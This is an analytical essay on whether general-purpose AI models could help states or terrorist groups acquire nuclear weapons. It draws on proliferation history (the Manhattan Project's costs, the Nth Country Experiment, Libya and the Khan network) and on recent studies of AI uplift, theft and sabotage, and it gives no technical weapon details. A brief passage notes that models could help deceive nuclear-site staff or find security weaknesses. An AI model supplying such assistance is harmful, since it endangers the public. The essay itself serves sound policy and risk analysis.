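# Nuclear proliferation risks from AI models, and government-industry partnerships to restrict sensitive information

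## What stands between a would-be proliferator and a nuclear weapon

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the materials and knowledge to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected sixty years ago. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, published in *Risk Analysis*, attributes the low number to a robust non-proliferation regime, meaning the treaties, inspections and export controls that governments have built up since then. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

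General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are a new proliferation concern. They learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject, so a model that can tutor a student in nuclear engineering might also help someone who wants a bomb. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. The people best placed to judge how much these models would help a proliferator mostly work for governments, and much of what they know is secret.

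In the United States, those people work for or under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. It oversees the national laboratories whose scientists design the country's nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. In August 2025, ExchangeMonitor (2025), a trade publication, reported that the NNSA was partnering with the AI company Anthropic on a tool to determine whether an AI is passing on nuclear knowledge that someone could misuse.

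How much an AI model would help a would-be proliferator depends on whether lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to building a bomb, a question much older than AI. If it isn't, a model that supplies knowledge changes little.

### What a weapon takes

Would-be proliferators include both states and terrorist groups. A state programme has territory, a budget, universities and years to work, and it usually needs all of them because it has to build an industry before it can build a bomb. A terrorist group has none of these and could hardly build an enrichment plant in secret, so it would depend on material that someone else made and failed to guard. It would also settle for a single crude device with no missile to carry it.

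A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without causing a nuclear explosion. It could contaminate a neighbourhood and frighten a whole city, but it could not destroy the city. It needs no fissile material, so the scarcity of fissile material is not an obstacle to building one.

Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), knowledge, and an organisation with the skill and money to bring the two together and keep at it for years. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, the historian Michael Dennis gives a longer list, which he calls incomplete: the material itself, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, somewhere to test, and institutions able to run a very large construction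 project. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, adds that capability does not produce a weapon unless somebody intends to have one, and that most states that could build a bomb have not tried.

Knowledge comes in two forms, explicit and tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A book can hold it and a computer can copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another, and that written instructions do not fully convey. The usual example is riding a bicycle. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, said that "we can know more than we can tell".

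Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s, but physicists elsewhere still could not build one without somebody from Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimentalists in America, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington, to be sure it would work.

Tacit knowledge can eventually be built into equipment. Dennis also describes the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make the reaction work. Manufacturers have since built that skill into machines that laboratories can buy, and an industrial customer can now buy a particle accelerator in much the same way. How much of a barrier tacit knowledge poses in any field therefore depends on what equipment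 is for sale at the time.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The American wartime programme left good records of its spending. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the nuclear secrecy historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), breaks that spending down by site through the end of 1945. Its figures match those in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Where the money went | Purpose | 1945 dollars | Share |
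|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Mainly uranium enrichment | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the reactors | $27 million | 1% |

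Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plants to produce fissile material, and 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. Nearly three quarters of the total was classed as "plant", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". He gives a similar explanation for Germany's failure to build a bomb, arguing that its physicists were not so far behind in their understanding but that the country never reached the stage of industrial production.

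This is strong support for the view that obtaining the material is the hard part, at least for a state that starts from nothing, though it is weaker than the percentages make it look. A budget measures how much concrete and labour a job took, not how likely the job was to fail. The Americans also paid to try several methods of enrichment at once because they did not know which would work. A later programme that copies a proven method can avoid most of that expense.

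Building and running the production plants also took a lot of knowledge. Wellerstein points out that the US government's official account of the Manhattan Project, published in 1945, concentrated on the physics because it was not very secret. The account left out what he calls the really hard stuff, which was the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how of the plants. Much of the 80% therefore paid for people to learn how to make fissile material, so in a state programme the cost of material can't be cleanly separated from the cost of knowledge. A group that steals its material doesn't need to know how to make it, and the project's spending figures don't apply to that case.

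### Three physicists and a student

Two episodes tested only the design part of the problem. The better test was the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, the forerunner of Livermore, ran from 1964 to 1967. The name came from analysts' worry about the "Nth" country to get nuclear weapons, after France became the fourth in 1960. The laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do with only unclassified sources (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

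It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a permanent job at the laboratory. Under the operating rules, which the National Security Archive has published with the other surviving declassified records, they had to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield, a weapon that in small numbers would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. They could use the open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They held security clearances because US law would treat whatever they designed as secret from the moment they designed it, but they had to conscientiously avoid classified information.

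The laboratory tried to keep experts' reactions from revealing information to the physicists. A committee monitored the work, and the physicists could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that the laboratory wanted to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

The project was meant to last a year and took about three. The physicists had a first complete design at the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. In April 1967, people with access to the classified facts assessed the design on paper in a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then gave secret briefings around the government, and learned only after their last briefing at Livermore whether the design would have worked. Dobson remembered Frank telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

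Three young physicists who started without weapons experience produced a design that professionals judged workable. This is direct evidence against the claim that a secret formula protects the world. They chose the harder of two basic approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the experiment remarked that a real government might have cared less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

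The steps the experiment left out are at least as important. Nobody made or obtained fissile material, shaped it, or assembled or detonated a device. The physicists assumed that a production complex and several hundred staff would be available. In the report's cost appendix, plutonium production is the major expense, at an estimated $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them.

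The participants were also unusual. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report has a section on "possible security leaks" they had noticed there and in the open literature, though censors have blacked out the details. Americans with decades of test data then judged the design. A real Nth country would have had to decide whether to trust its design without their favorable verdict.

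The Department of Energy's reviewers withheld the bibliography of the 1967 report, and it is still secret, although every item in it was unclassified. They evidently think a good selection of public sources can be sensitive even when no single source is.

The second episode is better known but is weaker evidence. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, wrote a paper describing a design for a crude bomb. He wanted to show that Ted Taylor, a former weapons designer, was right to argue that obtaining fissile material was the only real barrier left and that governments should guard it much better. Phillips worked from declassified books and reports, some physics of his own and telephone calls to companies. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, told him in advance that he would not give him any classified information. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation.

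When newspapers picked up the story, Phillips became known as the "A-Bomb Kid". In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, Lange recalls that the public finally understood that no real nuclear secrets were left. Much of the coverage drew nearly the opposite lesson, that a student had somehow obtained the secrets. Someone from the Pakistani embassy asked for a copy, and Phillips went to the FBI.

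Dyson later wrote that Phillips's sketch was too rough for the question of whether it would have worked to have any meaning. The part on how Phillips had found his information gave him the shivers, because a twenty-year-old had collected so much of it so fast. That emphasis seems right. The case is decent evidence that the public record was already rich by the mid-1970s and that a motivated amateur could search it quickly. It is poor evidence that a student can design a bomb, since nobody subjected the design to anything like Livermore's review, and it has no bearing on whether Phillips could have built one.

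### What paper does not carry

Even as he presented the Nth Country Experiment as a success, Frank questioned the old idea that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), draws on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. It concludes that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to go through something like inventing them again. *Irreversibility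 and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Some of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had expected the bomb to be easy once they had the material. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary of the work for *The Independent*, they recount how the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too simple. Los Alamos, which took four per cent of the project's budget, ended up needing several thousand people, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

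Countries that tried to copy an existing bomb also took years. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, but they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain, several of whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, took longer still and ended with a noticeably different design.

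The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the delay fits both the claim that skill is the bottleneck and the claim that material is. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war required a massive effort. If that took most of the four years, better-taught designers would only have waited longer for plutonium.

Dennis describes two cases in which material was less of a problem. One is Livermore, which the United States founded in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory with access to all the explicit knowledge that Los Alamos had. Its first two tests fizzled, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. Livermore's staff were well trained, but they were trying to do something new with unfamiliar materials and techniques, so their failures are weaker evidence that a group content to copy an existing design would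 fail.

Pakistan offers a cleaner test of whether fissile material and a proven design are enough. According to press accounts that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two in 1982. Dennis judges that the gift had a minimal effect on the speed of the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the bomb. This is the best single case for the importance of skill, but it rests on newspaper reports and a guess about how quickly Pakistan would have moved without the gift.

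Other states have tried to acquire the skill by hiring people who have it. On Dennis's reading of a 2011 IAEA report, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor, which suggests that it did not think documents were enough. India and Israel seem to have taken the slower route of drawing on what their scientists had learned in civilian nuclear programmes.

Dennis reports that the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. These figures describe the people who refine advanced weapons for a superpower's arsenal, and are easily misapplied to building a first crude bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out somebody building one reasonably quickly by taking short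 cuts, and that South Africa to some extent did so. The evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier is therefore weakest for a terrorist group with stolen material, which is the case that frightens people most.

### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the closest thing to a retail business in nuclear weapons technology. He worked for URENCO, the European uranium enrichment company, in the 1970s and became a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme before he began selling. Reuters, which obtained a confidential IAEA report, described a network active in 12 countries that had smuggled weapon blueprints to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Customers with enough money could order both equipment and documents, so their progress is a test of whether purchases can replace an industrial and scientific base.

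Libya began its nuclear programme in 1973 and later admitted that it had sought weapons from the mid-1980s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya imported more than 2,200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, between 1978 and 1981. It also reports that a foreign expert spent about a decade helping Libyan technicians develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but that they had not produced a working one by the time he left in 1992.

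Khan made his first offer to Libya in January 1984. The Libyans turned it down because the official who heard it felt the country could not meet the scientific and industrial demands. According to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Libya at first told inspectors that its dealings with Khan began in 1995, and admitted to the earlier meeting only after members of Khan's network gave a different account. A second round of talks led to an agreement and some documentation, which the Libyans thought was not worth the price.

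Libya's serious purchases began in 1995. It received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and by October 2000 it had successfully tested a single machine. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Components for these began arriving in quantity in December 2002 but never amounted to complete machines. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also supplied documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon.

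Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. It said it had enriched no uranium. The IAEA found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya lacked the capability to design or manufacture weapon components. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Khan's "short cuts" did not bring the country appreciably closer to a bomb because its scientific and industrial base had little capacity to absorb technology.

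Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, interviewed Libyan officials for *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), which details what "low capacity" meant in Libya. It describes scientists who often did not turn up for work and whom the regime could not sack because it had too few. Staff left some expensive equipment in its packaging for fear that the erratic electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet research reactor. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and those that remained could not plan or review a complicated technical project. An account of her research in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* calls the programme "a series of initiatives that collapsed, one after the other". The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* similarly concludes that the most ordinary practical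 details decide whether such a programme succeeds.

Libya is good evidence that documents and equipment alone do not produce a weapon, but it is only one country, and an unusually disorganised one. Iraq's programme was also chaotic, with agencies that blamed each other and scientists who hid bad news from Saddam Hussein. Yet Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait. Dennis has a lower opinion of the Iraqis, who were relying on an enrichment method from the 1940s, but he too accepts that they might have built a bomb eventually. Libya also stopped only a year after the large shipments began, so nobody knows what another ten years of deliveries would have achieved. The IAEA says it could not fully reconstruct some parts of Libya's programme, and it describes its findings on several of Libya's statements only as "not inconsistent"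 with them, a phrase it uses when it lacks the information to confirm a statement.

Near the end of its report, the IAEA noted that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. The agency called this a matter of serious concern, and it remains one because shutting down a smuggling network does not delete its files.

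### Two readings

One reading of this history is that the barrier is fissile material. *Open-Source Nukes* (Muth, 2025) states this view about as strongly as anyone, arguing that the paramount safeguard against nuclear weapons is the "natural scarcity and careful custody of fissile materials", rather than secrecy about how to build them. Muth calls this a minority view, but others also rank material first. Taylor argued something similar in the 1970s, and the National Security Archive says in passing that access to fissile material remains the most significant barrier. But the Archive says in the same sentence that it is hard to fault the special protection of design information. Someone can rank material first and still want designs kept secret. Muth's more controversial claim is that secrecy adds little when the material is under guard.

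The other reading is that knowledge and skill still slow programmes down and sometimes stop them. Dennis, who holds a moderate version of this view, calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, and the delay gives other governments time for diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage. He does not expect this lack to indefinitely hold back a state with money, patience and a civilian nuclear industry, and he cites North Korea as the example.

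Which reading fits better depends on who wants the bomb. The first fits a terrorist group well, because such a group cannot make fissile material and no amount of expertise can replace it. Selden, asked decades after his experiment, thought a group could manage a weapon if it were technically very capable and had a lot of resources, which partly supports the second reading. The two readings are harder to separate for a state, because making fissile material takes great skill. Libya had a weapon design but no fissile material, so on the first reading, better instruction in bomb-making would not have helped it. But it lacked the material because its people could not make the machines work, and they had not learned how in some twenty years, despite having a resident expert and Khan's documents.

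## How general-purpose AI could lower the barriers

An AI model cannot supply fissile material, but it might make some of the work of developing a weapon easier. The usual term for this is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A physicist who already has a university library, a search engine and commercial simulation software gets little uplift from a model that only supplies the same things more conveniently.

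A general-purpose model could plausibly help in five ways. It could find and combine open literature, stand in for an expert adviser, or do engineering and simulation work. It could help a weapons programme buy what it needs and stay hidden. It could also help someone steal nuclear material from a civilian facility, or sabotage one.

Most of the evidence is expert opinion, because there are hardly any real cases to study. Bajema and Zarka spent a year gathering it for a study that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) published in September 2025. They began with a literature review and interviews, then sent out a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and finally held a workshop where experts worked through near-term scenarios. Respondents answered only on their own fields and could skip questions, so most of the core nuclear questions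 received 20 to 42 answers. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies, and the researchers deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments.

The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". On nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka sum up their finding as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI could make an existing programme faster or cheaper without opening the field to people who could not otherwise enter it. Because AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, or replace hands-on experience of assembling complex nuclear systems, they conclude that it does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a weapons programme.

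A survey of a few dozen specialists cannot settle the matter, and the published results use phrases such as "most respondents agreed" instead of percentages. Bajema and Zarka also warn that nuclear experts can grow complacent about AI because their own field moves so slowly, a warning that could apply to their own respondents. The study also predates the models of 2026. Its age doesn't affect what it says about uranium and plutonium, but its judgements about what models can do need rechecking for each way a model might help.

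### Finding and combining open literature

Anyone who wanted to learn about nuclear weapons from public sources used to have to work out which ones mattered and which were wrong. The sources are scattered across disciplines, languages and decades. The secret reading list from the Nth Country Experiment would save a newcomer much of that work.

Language models can search, translate and summarise sources, and point out where two of them disagree. Bajema and Zarka describe the science behind nuclear weapons as fairly simple and well documented in the open literature, which makes it easy for AI to mine. Specific design information is classified and much harder to get, but Bajema and Zarka worry that weapons establishments are digitising more of it, which would leave more for an AI-assisted hacker to steal.

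Models also make things up, and a reader who lacks the training to notice may be worse off than before. But they do save time. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that four popular AI platforms could assemble already known information into viable attack plans within hours, rather than weeks or months, though it did not test a nuclear case.

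Saving that time may not matter much to a state, because a weapons programme can finish no sooner than its slowest part. The Nth Country physicists needed about two and a half years to reach a final design. A government building its production plants at the same time could have waited that long for the design without delaying its programme.

Small groups and poorer states gain more because they have fewer people to do the reading. Many of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that this would help them much, reasoning that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. That is a fair objection for someone who asks one question and stops, but it is less convincing for someone who keeps asking for a year. Everyone starts with basic questions, including the three physicists at Livermore, and a model that answers those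 can then answer harder ones.

### Standing in for an expert

Libya, and apparently Iran, relied on foreign experts as well as documents. Such experts are scarce and expensive, and intelligence services can notice them, but not a model running on somebody's own computer.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog suggest that models trained on open scientific literature, simulation data and technical manuals might do an expert's job, guiding less experienced people through the later stages of a weapons programme. In their worst case, the most advanced models rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. They also point out that this could happen without anyone building an AI specifically to make bombs. Companies train general models in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning because customers pay for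 those skills, which are also useful in a weapons programme.

How much a model can help depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. Some of what an experienced engineer knows is tacit only because nobody wrote it in the manual, and a model trained on thousands of related manuals, papers and forum posts might fill in a good deal of it. Some of it is judgement about what to try when a process fails. A model can help with that too if the user can describe accurately what went wrong, but noticing the right thing often takes experience. The rest is hands-on skill, and a chatbot would have been a poor replacement for Merle Tuve's Berkeley graduate, who could reach into the cyclotron.

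Bajema and Zarka largely agree. They accept that AI can record experts' insights and suggest fixes, but say it cannot reproduce a good technician's dexterity and improvisation. They add that AI may require new tacit knowledge, because teams have to learn how to work with it and when to distrust it. They do not rule out that robots might eventually take over some of the manual work, which would weaken the argument considerably.

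Allison and Herzog discuss the political scientist Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb emerging technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. They reply that AI is different because so many people already use it at work, and they compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison addresses the difficulty of finding staff who can use AI, but not the disorganisation of a programme like Libya's.

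An AI adviser would therefore most help a state that has functioning institutions and a civilian nuclear industry but no experience with weapons. Such a state has people who can act on good advice but no senior experts to give it. A terrorist group with one or two capable engineers might also benefit, but only after it obtained nuclear material.

### Doing the engineering

Until recently, a model could explain a calculation, but a person had to set it up, run it and work out why it had crashed. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. A weapons programme needs many engineers and programmers. If agents can do part of their work, the programme could manage with a smaller staff, which would also be easier to hide.

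The best public examples come from laboratories that already had plenty of experts. NEI Magazine's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes how Lawrence Livermore gave a language model a hand-drawn diagram and a plain-English request for a fusion experiment. The model prepared the simulation, ran thousands of variations and produced a new design for the target, the small capsule at the centre of the experiment. The language model was open source, but Livermore had trained it further on internal documentation for the laboratory's own simulation code. An outsider could have downloaded the same open-source model but would have lacked the documentation, the code and the physicist who drew the diagram.

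Aires Tide is a larger-scale example of the same thing. It is a cone-shaped flight test vehicle, not a weapon, that stands about 11 feet tall and measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Announcing the vehicle in June, the NNSA (2026) said that AI, supercomputing and 3D printing had made it 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than traditional manufacturing would have.

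Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that engineers used AI tools to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put components such as sensors, and to improve how it coped with heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used AI to optimise the payload and also contributed modelling and simulation. The team then printed the body in under six days. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they designed, built and tested several vehicles, which Sandia says would normally take about two years.

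These figures come from the organisations that ran the project and want to do more like it. Cutting two years to five months is also closer to a fivefold speed-up than a sevenfold one, although the two claims may measure different things. Nobody has published how much of the time saved came from AI rather than the printer, and printing the pieces all at once clearly saved a lot by itself. In May the NNSA dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests, but Sandia National Laboratories describes the version in its 19 May drop as half-size, and says that Aires Tide was a concept demonstrator not meant for production.

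Even with those caveats, the project is good evidence that AI can speed up hardware engineering at an institution with decades of practice, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. Three weapons laboratories and a production plant worked on Aires Tide, using two of the world's most powerful computers. Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, says in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the AI was a commercial frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) that the government licensed and ran on classified computers with no outside connection. He uses the article to reassure readers that not just anyone can tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and get something useful back.

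He is probably right about "just anyone", though his argument relies on the classified system's outputs staying with the government. The underlying model was a commercial product, and it presumably had the general engineering skill that made it useful before the laboratories installed it. The laboratories added specialised data, software and people who could tell a good design from a bad one, and a country with a serious aerospace industry already has some of these.

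Bajema and Zarka expected AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already optimised their designs, and suggested that it might matter more to countries starting out. Aires Tide is a partial counterexample, because an advanced state found plenty to speed up in the engineering around the warhead. A newcomer given the same help would find it harder to check its simulations, which are only as trustworthy as the experiments they have been tested against. The American laboratories already have records of those experiments, but a newcomer would have to carry out its own, and some of them are hard to hide.

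### Buying things and staying hidden

A secret programme has to get equipment past export controls and then hide its factories. Khan's customers got past the controls by paying a smuggler. AI could do some of a smuggling network's office work, including research and correspondence. Allison and Herzog are more concerned about AI combined with 3D printing and other advanced manufacturing, which might let a country make parts it would otherwise have to import, leaving no suspicious orders to detect.

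Somebody still has to make or ship the goods, and producing fissile material generally requires large buildings or gives off detectable emissions. Turning the material into a weapon can be done in small laboratories and is much harder to observe, so inspectors have concentrated on the material. They also have AI, which already helps analysts examine satellite images and look for odd patterns in trade data.

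Allison and Herzog turn this contest into a mathematical model. They intend it as a way of organising the argument, not as a forecast. P(t) stands for how well proliferators can evade detection in year t, and D(t) for how well the rest of the world can detect them. The Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A negative index means the inspectors are ahead, and a positive one means whoever is hiding a programme is ahead. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which reflects a general view that inspectors are currently well ahead. P follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off towards a ceiling of 120, because materials and physics limit a programme however good its design tools are. D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme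 in 1991.

In the "Limited AI" scenario, models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, and the technologies that help proliferators double roughly every three years. The curve is then:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

Detection rises from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. P reaches 55 after 6.27 years, and from then on the hiders are ahead. To get from this to a risk, the model needs the chance of catching a secret programme:

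Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is 98% when the inspectors are 10 points ahead, 55% when the two sides are level, and 12% when the inspectors are 10 points behind. It never drops below 10%, on the assumption that there is always some chance of discovery. The model also assumes that a state somewhere in the world starts a secret dash for a weapon about once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Multiplying that rate by the chance of escaping detection and adding up over ten years gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts, which corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.17) ≈ 0.16).

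A quicker calculation gives the same answer, because the chance of detection collapses within a few points of the crossover, when the hiders overtake the inspectors. After the crossover, 3.73 years of the decade are left. Each year has a 5% chance of an attempt, and each attempt has a 90% chance of escaping notice, so the result is 3.73 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.17. The same shortcut comes within about 0.01 of the published results for the two scenarios with faster AI. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the year of the crossover.

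| Scenario | Doubling time of enabling technology | Year hiders pull ahead | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With much better detection | With opportunistic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

"Much better detection" means three large upgrades, in years 1, 3 and 6, instead of the two modest ones. In the last column, that improvement is removed and the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold as states notice that hiding has become easier. In the fastest scenario, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade is then 76%.

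That figure is alarming, but it is mostly a product of the assumptions. The crossover date depends on the doubling times, which Allison and Herzog take from other technologies. The slowest matches the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery. The middle one is based on the pace of improvement in computer chips and the gap between two OpenAI models. The fastest is based on how quickly some AI capabilities have been doubling. None of these rates measures how well anyone can hide an enrichment plant, since a model can become twice as good at programming without halving the heat the plant gives off.

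The attempt rate matters just as much, since doubling it doubles the result. Allison and Herzog defend a rate of 0.05 per year by assuming that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance of making an attempt in a given year. Counting the secret programmes that have come to light since 1991 gives them a similar number. The fourfold increase has less support. They say it rests on plausibility rather than precedent, and it accounts for most of the difference between 0.40 and 1.44. One of their sensitivity claims also looks wrong. They say raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

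The baseline also assumes that AI makes concealment easier every year, while detection gains only nine points in a decade. Governments may be that slow to adopt AI, but the results would be quite different if inspectors adopted it promptly. A more robust finding is that, in the steeper scenarios, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size.

The model applies poorly to terrorists, who would not be building a production complex that needed hiding. AI help with procurement and concealment is most useful to a state that already knows how to make fissile material and has held back partly for fear of being caught.

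### Theft and sabotage

A model might also help a terrorist group steal fissile material, so AI could be a concern even if material is the real barrier to a bomb.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) describes a series of workshops the Forum held with the VCDNP in 2025. The Forum is an industry body through which leading AI developers share safety practice. At the workshops, experts in AI and nuclear security considered whether the most advanced models could help malicious people steal material potentially usable in a nuclear device, or sabotage a nuclear facility in a way that seriously harms people and the environment. Sabotage would not give anyone a bomb, but the attacker would not need to obtain fissile material.

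Civilian sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strictest reserved for the most sensitive material. Part of that protection is that outsiders do not know exactly how a site is secured. The experts identified three AI capabilities that could in theory weaken it:

- combining scattered public information to find weaknesses
- planning complicated attacks
- deceiving or manipulating staff and systems

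All three also apply to other critical infrastructure, and all depend on getting and combining information about facilities and people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public, and that this openness may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them one at a time.

Even with a plan, attackers would still need people, equipment and probably an insider, and they would have to escape armed guards with the material. Terrorist groups would gain most from this kind of help, but mainly before an attack, when they are choosing a target and deciding whether to try. A state that could build its own plant would have much less reason to risk stealing material.

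The Frontier Model Forum concludes that malicious people are held back mainly by the difficulty of getting suitable nuclear material, and much less by a lack of dangerous knowledge. It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may therefore deserve more attention than testing AI models. This conclusion suits the interests of the Forum's members, who build AI models. However, one would expect nuclear security specialists to say the same, and it is consistent with the history of who has and has not built a bomb.

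The organisers deliberately left weapons development out of the workshops, since the experts said at the start that it was hard to make progress on it without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The workshops therefore do not show that models are no help with weapons. The Forum also calls its findings preliminary. They are a list of things worth investigating, and nobody at the workshops measured whether a model made an attack more likely to succeed.

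### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told *Wired* in October 2025 that a language model is only as good as its training data. She argued that there is no scientific reason to expect nuclear capabilities to emerge in a model that was not trained on nuclear secrets. She also used this argument to question what government tests of such models can prove.

This argument has considerable merit. Bajema and Zarka similarly say that relevant data on weapons is often scarce, classified or unavailable, and that AI without good data may be useless or dangerously misleading. Some of what the weapons laboratories know consists of experimental measurements. A model cannot recall unpublished measurements, and it cannot reliably infer them.

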